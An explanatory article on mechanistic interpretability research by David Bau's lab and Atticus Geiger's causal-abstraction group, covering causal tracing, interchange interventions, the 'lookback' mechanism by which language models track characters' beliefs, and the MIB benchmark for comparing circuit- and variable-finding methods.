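# The joint work of David Bau's lab with Atticus Geiger and other causal abstraction researchers

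## Who are the two groups, and how did their methods come together?

Mechanistic interpretability studies the computations inside neural networks that produce their outputs. Much of this work is experimental. Researchers run a network, overwrite some internal quantity partway through, and record what happens to the output. David Bau's lab at Northeastern University has used such experiments largely to find where in a language model a piece of information affects the output. Atticus Geiger and colleagues at Stanford University have used them to test whether a network follows a particular algorithm. They also developed causal abstraction, a mathematical theory that defines what it means for a network to follow an algorithm. Bau and Geiger have also published together since 2025.

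### The people and their shared papers

Geiger finished a PhD in linguistics at Stanford in 2023, advised by Christopher Potts and Thomas Icard and also mentored by Noah Goodman. All three also co-authored the main theoretical papers on causal abstraction. In October 2023, Geiger started a remote non-profit with a grant from Open Philanthropy, the Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group, which papers shorten to Pr(Ai)²R. Geiger writes on a personal homepage that the group works on theoretical foundations for interpretability, with the goal of finding better methods for understanding and controlling AI.

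Bau worked on image generators before language models. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, counts that work among the influences on current research because it showed that intervening on specific neurons could change what appeared in a generated picture. The survey came from Bau's side alone, without Geiger. Seven of its thirteen authors list Northeastern, Bau's university, as their affiliation.

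Several people have worked with both groups. Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion in Israel wrote with Bau as early as 2022 and co-wrote two of the three papers that Bau and Geiger share. Aaron Mueller, the survey's first author, was at Northeastern when its preprint came out in 2024 and then led a benchmark with Geiger. Jiuding Sun, another of the survey's authors, moved from Northeastern to Stanford before it was published and was first author of a 2025 paper with Geiger and Potts.

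Bau is a co-author of only three of the twenty publications listed on ML Anthology's index page *Geiger, Atticus*. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) is a review with 29 authors, so it is weak evidence that the two worked together. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2026), which has eight authors, is a much closer collaboration. It studies how a model keeps track of what the characters in a story believe. The third paper is *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods.

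*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) includes a statement of each author's contributions. Belinkov alone is credited with conceiving the project. Mueller, Geiger and Sarah Wiegreffe led its tracks. Nikhil Prakash, Adam Belfki and Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman, all of Northeastern, wrote code, as did Geiger. Bau's contribution is listed under editing, which covers all 23 authors. This suggests that Geiger worked on the benchmark more with members of Bau's lab than with Bau himself.

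Stanford's direct role is even smaller. Jing Huang is the only MIB author with a Stanford affiliation. Potts, Icard and Goodman did not co-author any of the three papers, though Potts gave early feedback on MIB, according to its acknowledgements. Stanford mainly contributed the method that Geiger developed there.

### What researchers change inside a model

The language models in question are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector of numbers for each. Researchers call that vector, as it changes from layer to layer, the residual stream, because each layer adds to it instead of replacing it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the update for token $i$ at layer $l$ as

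$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $a$ is the contribution of attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and $m$ is the contribution of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network that works on one token at a time.

A causal model is a set of variables with rules for computing each from others. The update above is such a rule, so a transformer is a causal model, but it has far too many variables for anyone to read. The method taught in school for adding two numbers is also a causal model, with a handful of variables. A mediator is any internal part of the network through which an input affects the output. Researchers find out what a mediator does by activation patching, which means replacing its value during a run, usually with its value from another run, and measuring the change in output.

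### Causal tracing and the trouble with editing

Meng, Bau and their co-authors wanted to know where GPT models store facts. Their form of patching, causal tracing, runs the model three times for each fact.

1. In the clean run the model reads, say, "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save every internal activation.
2. In the corrupted run they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer, with a spread three times the normal variation of such vectors. The model loses much of its information about the subject, and "Seattle" becomes less probable.
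3. In the restored run they add the noise again, but at one token and one layer they put back the saved clean vector, and let the model compute everything after it as usual.

If $P$ is the probability of the right answer in the clean run and $P_*$ is its probability in the corrupted run, the total effect of the noise is $P - P_*$. The indirect effect of a single vector is the probability of the right answer when only that vector is restored in the corrupted run, minus $P_*$. Restoring a vector with a large indirect effect can be almost enough by itself to recover the right answer, even though the subject is still corrupted.

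Across 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector, at layer 15 over the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Meng and colleagues had expected strong effects at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to produce its answer, but the effect at the subject's last token was a new finding. When they restored MLP and attention contributions separately, the MLPs accounted for most of the effect at that token, with a peak of 6.6 points against 1.6 for attention. When they repeated the restoration with the MLPs frozen in their corrupted state, restoring the lowest layers no longer had an effect. Freezing attention had no similar result.

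From this, they proposed that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the subject's last token, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They tested the idea with a method they named ROME, which rewrites the weights of one middle-layer MLP so that it returns a different fact. On a standard test, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

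That is weaker confirmation than it seems. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, NeurIPS 2023) compared tracing and editing one fact at a time, on 652 facts that the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J completed correctly. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing a layer should work better for facts that trace strongly to that layer, but it didn't. At layer 6, the default for ROME in that model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised that only to 94.8%.

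Some of this may be a ceiling effect. ROME scored above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to predict. But the ceiling also weakens the original argument, because an edit that works at nearly any layer can't confirm that the fact was in one place. They did find a link between tracing results and edit success when they made the editing task resemble tracing, with a noised subject and the true answer as the target. Even then, the choice of layer predicted far more of the variation in edit success. They still regard tracing as a reasonable way to localise information, but they object to using it to choose where to edit, and their results strongly support that objection.

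### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

Causal tracing shows where in a model an effect occurs and how large it is, but not what the vector at that location represents. Geiger's work with Potts and others, in papers from 2020 and 2021, started instead with a hypothesis about the algorithm a model uses. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents the full theory.

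The basic experiment is the interchange intervention. The experimenter runs the hypothesised algorithm on a base input, but sets one variable to the value it takes on a second, counterfactual input. They then do the same in the network and compare the results.

MIB gives the example of a hypothesis that a language model adds two-digit numbers by carrying the one. The causal model has variables for the digits, the carry, and the output. On the base input 17+25, the units add to 12, so the carry is 1 and the output is 42. On the counterfactual input 30+47, the units add to 7, so the carry is 0. If the carry is set to 0 while the causal model runs on 17+25, the tens digit becomes 1+2+0, the units digit stays 2, and the output is 32. This is the wrong sum, but it is exactly what the hypothesis predicts the language model will output if its own carry is changed in the same way.

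Next comes the network. The experimenter runs it on 30+47, saves the features of the residual stream that supposedly hold the carry, and writes them into a run on 17+25. If the network also outputs 32, that is one piece of evidence that those features play the part of the carry. (The case illustrates the method. The models that Mueller and colleagues tested in MIB showed at best faint signs of such a variable.)

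One match proves little, so researchers repeat the experiment over many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA. This is the share of matched interventions after which the network and the causal model give the same output:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,c)\in D} \mathbf{1}\left[H_{X\leftarrow c}(b) = N_{\Pi\leftarrow c}(b)\right]$$

$D$ is the set of pairs of a base input $b$ and a counterfactual input $c$. $H_{X\leftarrow c}(b)$ is the causal model's output on $b$ with the variable $X$ set to its value on $c$, and $N_{\Pi\leftarrow c}(b)$ is the network's output on $b$ with the features $\Pi$ set to their values on $c$. The bracket equals 1 if the two outputs match and 0 otherwise. If $b$ and $c$ are always the same input, the patch changes nothing, and IIA only measures how often the causal model and the network give the same output.

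When the pairs are random additions, both inputs have the same carry about half the time. The causal model then predicts no change, so a patch that did nothing would pass. MIB therefore includes pairs in which the output has to change.

A causal model is a causal abstraction of a network when matching interventions on the two always have matching effects. Geiger and colleagues show a perfect case with a small network whose weights they set by hand. Its input is four shapes in two pairs, and the right output is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The hypothesised algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then whether the two results agree. For the base input pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the output is "false". Replacing the second pair's result with the one from an input that ends in two triangles makes the results agree,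 and both the algorithm and the network switch to "true". With three shapes there are only 81 possible inputs, so one can check every interchange, and the algorithm and the network agree on all of them. Nobody can check every interchange on a large language model, so IIA there is an average over a sample, and it usually falls short of 100%.

### What converged and what did not

The joint benchmark, MIB, patches with values from counterfactual inputs rather than with noise. Mueller, Geiger and their co-authors repeat the usual reason, which is that a component then takes only values it would really take on some input. In causal tracing, the restored vector comes from a real input, but it is patched into a run where the subject has been noised and no longer corresponds to actual words. For Bau's side, the change was partly a return to earlier work. Meng and colleagues had credited the use of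 mediation analysis in language models to a 2020 paper by Jesse Vig and co-authors, and MIB cites that paper alongside Geiger's 2020 work as a source of the interchange intervention.

Counterfactual inputs can miss relevant components, as Mueller and colleagues explain in an appendix to the survey. For example, one can look for the neurons that track grammatical number by patching between "The key" and "The keys" and measuring the probabilities of "is" and "are". This isolates the neurons that respond to that contrast but misses everything else the task requires. Adding noise or setting components to zero finds more of the relevant components, but also many irrelevant ones. Counterfactual inputs also require someone to write pairs that differ in only one way.

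The question behind the experiment is where the two lines remain apart. Causal mediation analysis measures how much a component matters. The survey defines the indirect effect of a mediator $V$ on some measure $m$ of the output as

$$\text{IE} = m(V = v \mid X = x) - m(do(V = v') \mid X = x)$$

The indirect effect is the measure in a normal run on input $x$, minus the measure when the experimenter forces the mediator from its natural value $v$ to another value $v'$. The formula requires no hypothesis about what $V$ means, so it is useful for exploring, but a large effect can have several explanations. In the 17+25 example, if the patch from 30+47 had produced 64 instead of 32, the indirect effect could have been just as large. But since 64 is 17+47, the patched features would have held the whole second number, not the carry. Only a comparison with a causal model can distinguish these two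 cases.

Each group's theory covers the other's method. Geiger and co-authors list causal mediation analysis and causal tracing among the methods that causal abstraction unifies. They treat mediation as abstraction by a chain of three variables, the simplest causal model with a variable between input and output. The survey classes Geiger's search methods as techniques that optimise the result of a mediation analysis, and it treats interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) as the usual measure of one criterion, whether behaviour changes as a hypothesis predicts. Both descriptions can be right because the operation is the same. The practical difference is whether the researcher has to commit to an algorithm beforehand.

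The groups' software differs in the same way. According to the survey, pyvene, a library from the Stanford side, specifically supports searching for subspaces that match a hypothesised variable, while Bau's Baukit and the newer NNsight give general access to a model's internals.

The survey is about which part of a network to treat as the mediator. Full layers are easy to search because there are few of them, but replacing a layer's entire output with its values from another input makes the model give the other input's answer. Single neurons are more fine-grained, but one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and there are far too many possible groups of neurons to try them all. Attention heads are fewer than neurons and show how information moves between tokens. However, they also tend to have several roles, and when an experimenter disables one, others sometimes compensate.

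The finest-grained option is a direction or subspace that spans multiple neurons. These can match human concepts more closely and allow more precise control. But finding them usually requires training an extra component, which may pick up a concept that the model never used. This concern applies directly to Geiger's methods, which use a causal model to guide their search for such subspaces. The survey therefore recommends subspaces for testing an existing hypothesis, and whole layers or neurons when the goal is only to locate or edit something.

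In the survey's preprint, then subtitled "A History, Survey, and Theoretical Grounding of Causal Interpretability", Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) complained that most studies invented their own evaluations, and asked for standard ones that would allow comparison across types of mediator. Mueller then led MIB with Geiger, and the benchmark appeared in 2025. When Mueller and colleagues published the survey in *Computational Linguistics* in March 2026, they cited MIB as one answer to that request. They noted that it measures how faithful an explanation is to the model and how small a part of the model it needs, but not whether the explanation holds on unfamiliar inputs or whether the part it picks out does anything else.

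## How do language models keep track of what a character believes?

Following a story often means keeping what a character believes apart from what is true. Psychologists test children for this ability with the Sally-Anne task. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who can track beliefs says that Sally will look in the basket, because Sally didn't see the move. Language models pass some of these tests and fail others, and their answers alone can't show whether they follow a systematic procedure or rely on surface patterns in the text. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues looked for such a procedure inside the models in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, a joint paper released as a preprint in May 2025 and presented at the ICLR conference in 2026.

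### The CausalToM stories

Causal experiments need pairs of stories that differ in one detail and still make sense. Existing benchmarks rarely allow this. For example, if a story depends on someone opening a floodgate, the rest no longer makes sense when the gate stays shut. Prakash and colleagues therefore wrote their own set of stories, CausalToM. Each story has two characters, two objects and two states (what the objects contain). In a typical one, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee.

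Under the prompt's instructions, characters only have beliefs about what they did or saw, and the model should otherwise answer "unknown". It should therefore answer "unknown" when asked what Bob believes the cup contains. In stories that add that Bob can observe Carla's actions, it should answer "coffee".

CausalToM is easier than the Sally-Anne task in one important way, because none of its characters has a false belief. Each container is filled only once, so a character either knows what is in it or doesn't. The main experiments therefore cover knowledge and ignorance. False beliefs appear only in an appendix, which uses a second dataset, BigToM.

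Most of the models that Prakash and colleagues tested did poorly. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, was right 72% of the time without sentences about who can see whom, and 31% with them. Three models scored above 80% in both conditions: Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. The most detailed results are for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which scored 95% and 92%. Each experiment uses 80 cases that the model answers correctly, so the findings explain only its correct answers.

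### First where, then what

The study starts with mediation analysis, the Bau lab's usual tool. The researchers gave the model a story about David and Carla but asked what Bob believed, so the answer was "unknown". They then patched in the vectors for "Bob" from a run on a story that included Bob, and recorded where this changed the answer to "beer". Similar tests for objects and drinks showed roughly how information moves through the model. Information about the character and object in the question travels from their earlier mentions in the story to the last token of the prompt. In later layers, information about the drink replaces it at that token, coming directly from the token where the story names the drink.

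The map shows where information moves through the model, but not what that information is. The last token might hold Carla's name, the word "cup", or something more abstract. To find out, Prakash and colleagues used causal abstraction, testing a candidate algorithm with interchange interventions.

### How a lookback works

The algorithm is built on ordering IDs, internal markers of whether an item came first, second and so on among items of its kind. Bob is the first character, the bottle the first object, and beer the first state. The model then uses these markers in a recurring pattern that the paper names a lookback:

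1. An early token holds a source reference, such as an ordering ID.
2. Attention copies the reference to a second token, where it serves as an address. Beside it is a payload, the information that the model may need later.
3. Attention also copies the reference to a third token, further on in the text, where it serves as a pointer.
4. At this third token, an attention head matches the pointer to the address and brings the payload forward.

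The match in the last step is ordinary attention. The head multiplies the vector $r_t$ at the current token by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, and the vector $r_s$ at each earlier token by a matrix $W_K$ to get a key. The weight it gives to token $s$ is

$$\alpha_{t\to s} \propto \exp\left(\frac{(W_Q r_t)^\top (W_K r_s)}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

where $d_k$ is the number of dimensions in a key. The pointer and the address don't have to be identical. They only need to give a large product after the two matrices have transformed them. The head then copies information from the tokens with the highest weights, and this is how the payload moves.

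A lookback needs two copies of the same reference, one beside the payload and one where the model will need the payload. An induction head, which continues repeated text, instead relies on information about a token that attention has passed only to the next token.

Prakash and colleagues suggest that models learn this pattern because they process a story before they reach the question. A model that stores addresses beside potentially useful information is prepared for many questions without having to work out any answers in advance.

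### One story, two lookbacks

In the example of Bob and Carla, suppose the model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains. The token "coffee" holds an address made of two ordering IDs, "second character" and "second object", and a payload, which is the ordering ID "second state". The mentions of Carla and the cup in the question supply a matching pointer, which moves to the last token. The first lookback, called the binding lookback, uses the pointer there to fetch "second state".

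So far the model has retrieved only "second state", not the word "coffee". In the answer lookback, it uses "second state" as a pointer to the same token, and this time the payload is the word itself.

The most telling experiment tests this second pointer. In the counterfactual input, Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, and Bob then fills the bottle with another new drink. The question stays the same, so the answer is "tea" and the pointer should be "first state". The researchers copied the last token's vector from this run into the original run, one layer at a time.

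Patching after layer 56 of the model's 80 changed the output from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then the vector holds the answer. Patching anywhere between layers 34 and 52 changed the output to "beer", which is neither run's answer and doesn't occur in the counterfactual story. "Beer" is the first state in the original story, and the causal model predicts this output if the vector holds a pointer to the first state. If the vector had held the word "tea", the output would have been "tea". If it had held Carla's name, the model would have found Carla's drink in the original story, which is coffee. This is strong evidence that the vector holds an ordering ID at these layers, at least in stories this short.

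To find the addresses and payloads of the binding lookback, Prakash and colleagues reversed the order of the two story sentences in the counterfactual. They replaced each drink's vector in the original run with the same drink's vector from the reversed story. The words stayed the same, but "beer" was now marked as the second item and "coffee" as the first. Doing this between layers 33 and 38 switched the model's answer to the other drink.

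Testing the source references took an extra step. Swapping the ordering IDs at the character and object tokens changes both the address and the pointer, so the two still match and the answer stays the same. The researchers therefore froze the vectors at the drink tokens, which kept the old addresses in place while the pointer changed. The pointer then matched the other drink's address, and the answer switched. This worked between layers 20 and 34. Without the freeze, the swap had no comparable effect, as the causal model predicts.

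The model probably doesn't answer a question about Carla's cup from the cup alone. In another experiment, when the researchers changed only the character's ordering ID and left the object's unchanged, the model's answer changed from "unknown" to a drink.

The evidence for the attention match is less direct, because these experiments replace residual stream vectors, not attention weights. An appendix shows that late attention heads have query weights aligned with the directions that hold the answer pointer, but this evidence is correlational. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) comes closer to a direct test by intervening on ordering-ID components in query-key space.

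### Desiderata-based masking

Patching a whole vector transfers all the information in it, not only the ordering ID. So Prakash and colleagues also patched a few directions at a time, which they chose using desiderata-based masking, a method from Bau's lab.

*Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata* (Davies, Nadeau and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for finding the parts of LLaMA-13B that retrieve a variable's value in arithmetic problems. A desideratum is a set of examples, each with an original input, an alternate input, and the output that should result from patching the right components. The method gives every component a weight between 0 and 1 that controls how much of it to patch. It adjusts the weights by gradient descent until the outputs match the targets, with a penalty that keeps the number of selected components small, then rounds each weight to 0 or 1.

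Davies and colleagues first required only that a new variable value should change the answer. The method selected MLPs in late layers, which probably write the finished result. Patching these also changed the answer when only the operation differed, so the researchers also required that switching between plus and minus not affect the patched output. The method then selected nine attention heads and one MLP out of 1,640 components. Patching these components met both requirements on more than 80% of new problems, including multiplication, which was not in the training examples.

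A year later, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, used masking to study how Llama-7B recalls which object is in which of seven boxes. They found 72 attention heads that together matched the full model's 66% accuracy without the other heads. To learn what these heads carry, they wrote separate desiderata for the object, the box label and the position in the list. The position test patches from a question about the third box in one list into a question about the first box in a second list. If a head carries position, the model should then name the third object in the second list. About 70% of the heads in two of the four groups carried position, and another group used it to fetch the object. This mechanism closely resembles the later answer lookback. The same heads also recovered at least 88% of the accuracy of three fine-tuned versions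 of the model.

In the belief study, the mask selects directions in the residual stream instead of heads. The researchers collected vectors from 500 samples and computed their singular vectors, a set of perpendicular directions that together describe how the samples vary. If $W$ is the projection onto the directions that the mask keeps, the patched vector is

$$h_{\text{new}} = W h_c + (I - W) h_o$$

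Here $h_c$ comes from the counterfactual run and $h_o$ from the original. The patch changes only the selected directions. This smaller patch had the predicted effect for both the answer pointer and the answer, as did patching the full vector.

### When one character can see another

If the story says that Bob can observe Carla, the model has to add Carla's action to what Bob knows. Prakash and colleagues propose a third lookback for this, in which the model creates a visibility ID at the sentence about who can see whom. One copy of the ID stays at that sentence as an address, and another moves to later tokens as a pointer.

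The researchers tested the lookback hypothesis by patching activations from a story where the character can see what happens into one where the character can't. Patching only the visibility sentence changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the right drink between layers 10 and 23. Patching only the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. Neither patch was enough on its own from layer 24 to 31. The lookback hypothesis explains this gap, because changing only the address or only the pointer leaves the two mismatched. Patching the visibility sentence and the question and answer tokens together restored the effect in those layers.

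This is weaker evidence than the "beer" result. Patching both ends replaces most of the places where information about visibility could be, so the effect would also return under many other mechanisms. The gap is more informative, but it might also appear if the information moved gradually from one place to the other.

The payload of this lookback is also undetermined. Prakash and colleagues speculate that it is the ordering ID of the observed character, because blocking attention from the second visibility sentence to earlier sentences lowered the success rate of the interventions. They can't confirm this with only two characters.

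### Other models and other stories

The researchers found the same overall pattern when they repeated the experiments in Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-405B, although limited computing power let them patch only full vectors in those models. They also tried stories with three characters, objects and states. All three models could answer questions about these stories when no character saw another. The researchers examined only Qwen2.5-14B's processing of these stories, and found the binding and answer lookbacks again. None of the models reliably solved the three-character stories with visibility, so the visibility lookback remains untested beyond two characters.

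BigToM has more natural stories and does include false beliefs. Its stories don't allow all of the experiments, and Prakash and colleagues describe the results as preliminary. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the effects appeared at similar depths:

| What the researchers patched | Layers with an effect, CausalToM | Layers with an effect, BigToM |
|---|---|---|
| Answer pointer at the last token | 34–52 | 33–51 |
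| Answer itself at the last token | after 56 | after 59 |
| Visibility sentence only | 10–23 | up to 17 |
| Question and later tokens only | after 31 | after 26 |

However, the directions that hold the answer pointer differ considerably between the two datasets, so a mask learned on CausalToM probably couldn't be used to identify beliefs in other kinds of stories, even if the algorithm is the same.

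### Longer lists

Two or three items are too few to show how well order works as a pointer. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested lists of up to 20 groups on ten tasks, using nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Geiger co-wrote both the lookbacks paper and this one, which is the main work that limits the lookbacks paper's scope.

The researchers use counterfactuals to distinguish three kinds of pointer. Suppose that in the original text Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the counterfactual, Ann comes second and loves pie, and the question is about Ann. The researchers patch the last token just before the model retrieves its answer. If the pointer is positional, the model should output the second item in the original list, "jam". If it is lexical, using the name in the question, the model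 should output what Ann loves in the original, "ale". If it is reflexive, it leads directly to the answer word, so the model should output "pie".

The output "pie" could also mean that the patch had carried over a finished answer. To check, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the counterfactual answer to "cod", a word that doesn't appear in the original text. Patching at the same layer did not make the model output "cod", but patching one layer later did. So the vector at the earlier layer holds a pointer, which fails if its target isn't in the original text.

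Position controlled the answer at the beginning and end of a list. In the middle of 20 groups, it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour. Many of the other answers came from groups close to the indicated position, which suggests that the positional signal is blurred there but not absent. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built this into a combined causal model, which gives each group $i$ a score:

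$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}$$

The positional term is a bell curve centered on position $i_P$, with a width $\sigma$ that depends on $i_P$. The lexical and reflexive terms raise the scores of only the groups their pointers lead to, $i_L$ and $i_R$ respectively. The $w$ terms are weights learned from data.

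On one task in Gemma-2-2B, the combined model's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the network's output probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match. A model that always picks the exact position scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 for treating all groups as equally likely. Position is more useful than that comparison suggests, since the bell curve alone, without the lexical or reflexive term, scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which item in the group the question asked for. The lookback structure of pointer, address and payload still holds, but the pointer contains more than an ordering ID.

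*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) repeated the positional test in Gemma-2-2B and again found that position worked well at the start and end of a list but poorly in the middle. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) found that models trained only on text relied on position, and that adding training on images led models to match items by content instead.

In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, Zhou (2026) measured how the vector at the last token changes when a question is about the second fact in a list instead of the first. Averaging this change over many lists gives a direction that can be added to the vector in a new list. With four facts, adding such directions made Qwen2.5-7B answer with the intended fact in 84% of cases, but Gemma-3-4B in only 54% and Llama-3.1-8B in only 36%. Random directions almost never worked.

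Zhou also found that the markers in the question's vector encode the order of facts rather than the order of names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third person but belongs to the second fact, and the vector for a question about Carol resembled those for second facts in at least 96% of cases. CausalToM can't be used to distinguish the two orders because its second character always acts in the second event.

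### Changing states and conflicting beliefs

The marble moves in the Sally-Anne task, but CausalToM's stories include no such change. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied how models, mostly CodeLlama-13B, handle boxes whose contents change. Simple classifiers trained on the last token's vector predicted with nearly 90% accuracy whether an object was in the box the question was about, but they could rarely identify which box each mentioned object was in. The model apparently keeps no running record of all the boxes and instead gathers the information it needs when it reaches the question.

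That fits the lookback account, and adding an object to a box did work much like a lookback. But when an object is removed, the model tags it in a way that suppresses it as an answer for every box, not just the one it was removed from. Tang and colleagues confirmed that this causes errors. A full account of the Sally-Anne task would therefore need more than the lookbacks found in CausalToM.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026) studied belief more directly in a follow-up, *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*. In their texts, Anna believes that a cup is blue when it is really red. In models from the Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families, they used distributed alignment search, which learns a subspace that behaves like a chosen variable under interchange interventions. Swapping the subspace that held the believed colour changed answers about reality almost as effectively, at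 87–95% of its full effect on average, so the subspace was not specific to belief. A separate subspace at the end of the question determined whether the model answered with the believed colour or the real one.

Steele and colleagues also compared beliefs stated in the text with beliefs the model must infer from what a character saw. In Qwen2.5-7B, changing what the character saw flipped the inferred belief in 99% of cases, while irrelevant information about visibility left the stated belief unchanged. They conclude that a stated belief needs no visibility lookback, and that an inferred belief uses the lookback to fill the same subspace. But they changed what the character saw only by editing the text, so the experiment doesn't confirm that the visibility lookback occurs inside the network. They also suspect that their selecting subspace is related to the pointers in the lookbacks paper, but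 they haven't tested this at the level of queries and keys.

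## Which methods best locate circuits and variables inside a model?

The belief study involved searching for both the places in a model that affect an answer and the directions that hold a particular variable. Researchers have many methods for both searches, but most studies had invented their own evaluations, so it was hard to know whether a reported improvement came from the method or the test. Mueller and colleagues built MIB to compare methods on the same evaluations. Its circuit track tests methods for finding the parts of a model that carry out a task, and its variable track tests methods for finding the features of a hidden vector that hold one variable of a causal model.

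### Tasks, models and test data

Both tracks use the same four tasks. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The arithmetic task consists of adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits. In the multiple-choice task (MCQA), the prompt states, for example, that a box is brown, and the model must pick the box's colour from four options. ARC consists of grade-school science questions, split into an easy and a challenge set. Interpretability researchers had studied the first two tasks heavily and the other two very little. The variable track adds RAVEL, a 2024 dataset about cities that Geiger and Potts co-created.

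MIB uses five models. Four are pretrained language models: GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters), Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). The fifth, an InterpBench model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known circuit, appears only in the circuit track. They test a pretrained model on a task only if its accuracy is at least 75%.

Every input comes with fixed counterfactual inputs, so all methods are tested with the same interventions. Most tasks also have a private test set, and researchers get a score on it by uploading their circuits or features to a public leaderboard. For IOI, the private set uses names and objects that don't occur in the public data, which makes it harder to tune a method to the test. The MCQA test sets have only 50 questions each, so small score differences on that task are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

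### How to score a circuit

A circuit is a part of the network that is responsible for a task. In MIB it is usually a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs and whose edges are the connections through which one component's output reaches another. To test a circuit, one keeps its edges as they are, sets everything outside it to the values from the counterfactual input, and checks how much of the model's behaviour survives. This share is the faithfulness of the circuit $C$:

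$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Here $m$ is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the counterfactual's answer, where logits are the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens. $N$ is the full model and $\emptyset$ is the model with every edge patched. Suppose the right answer is "Mary" and the counterfactual's answer is "John". In the full model, the logit for "Mary" is 4 points higher, so $m(N) = 4$. With every edge patched, the logit for "John" is 4 points higher, so $m(\emptyset) = -4$. If a circuit on its own gives "Mary" a logit 2 points higher, its faithfulness is $(2+4)/(4+4) = 0.75$.

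Faithfulness can exceed 1, because some components work against the right answer and a circuit that omits them prefers that answer more strongly than the model does. Whether that is good depends on what the circuit is for, so MIB has two scores. If $C_k$ is the circuit a method proposes when it may keep a share $k$ of the edges, they are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

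CPR, the circuit performance ratio, is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD, the circuit-model distance, is the area between that curve and 1, and 0 is best. A circuit with a faithfulness of 2 raises CPR but worsens CMD. CPR is therefore suited to finding the parts that help a model do a task, and CMD to explaining everything the model does, including its mistakes. In practice both are sums over nine circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the edges.

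### Attribution patching

The direct way to score an edge is to patch it alone and see how much $m$ changes. That takes a separate run of the model for every edge. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients. If an activation has the value $a_o$ on the original input and $a_c$ on the counterfactual, the estimate is

$$\Delta m \approx (a_c - a_o)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

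The gradient is the rate at which $m$ changes when the activation changes slightly. The estimate assumes that this rate stays constant from $a_o$ to $a_c$, but often it doesn't. If a component's effect has levelled off at the original input, the gradient there is close to zero, so attribution patching scores the component as unimportant even if replacing its value would change the answer.

Integrated gradients reduce this error. The method averages gradients taken at several points on a straight line between the original and the counterfactual, instead of using a single gradient. The version that did best in MIB moves the input embeddings along this line, and another version moves the internal activations.

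*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists MIB's scores beside those of later entries. On CPR, which measures how well a method finds components that help the model, integrated gradients over inputs beat plain attribution patching on all 11 combinations of model and task, averaging 1.56 against 0.93. On IOI in Qwen-2.5, it scored 1.63 against 0.26. The advantage nearly disappears on CMD, which measures how closely a circuit reproduces what the model does. There, integrated gradients did better on four combinations, worse on three and the same on four.

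Exact patching of single edges was too slow for most of the models. Where Mueller and colleagues ran it, it had a higher CPR than integrated gradients on IOI in GPT-2 (2.30 against 1.85), but a lower one on IOI in Qwen-2.5 (1.21 against 1.63) and on MCQA in the same model (0.85 against 1.16). An estimate can beat the exact quantity because exact patching changes one edge and leaves the others intact, whereas a circuit test changes most of the edges together. If two components can stand in for each other, patching either one alone does almost nothing, and a method that ranks edges by their separate effects may discard both.

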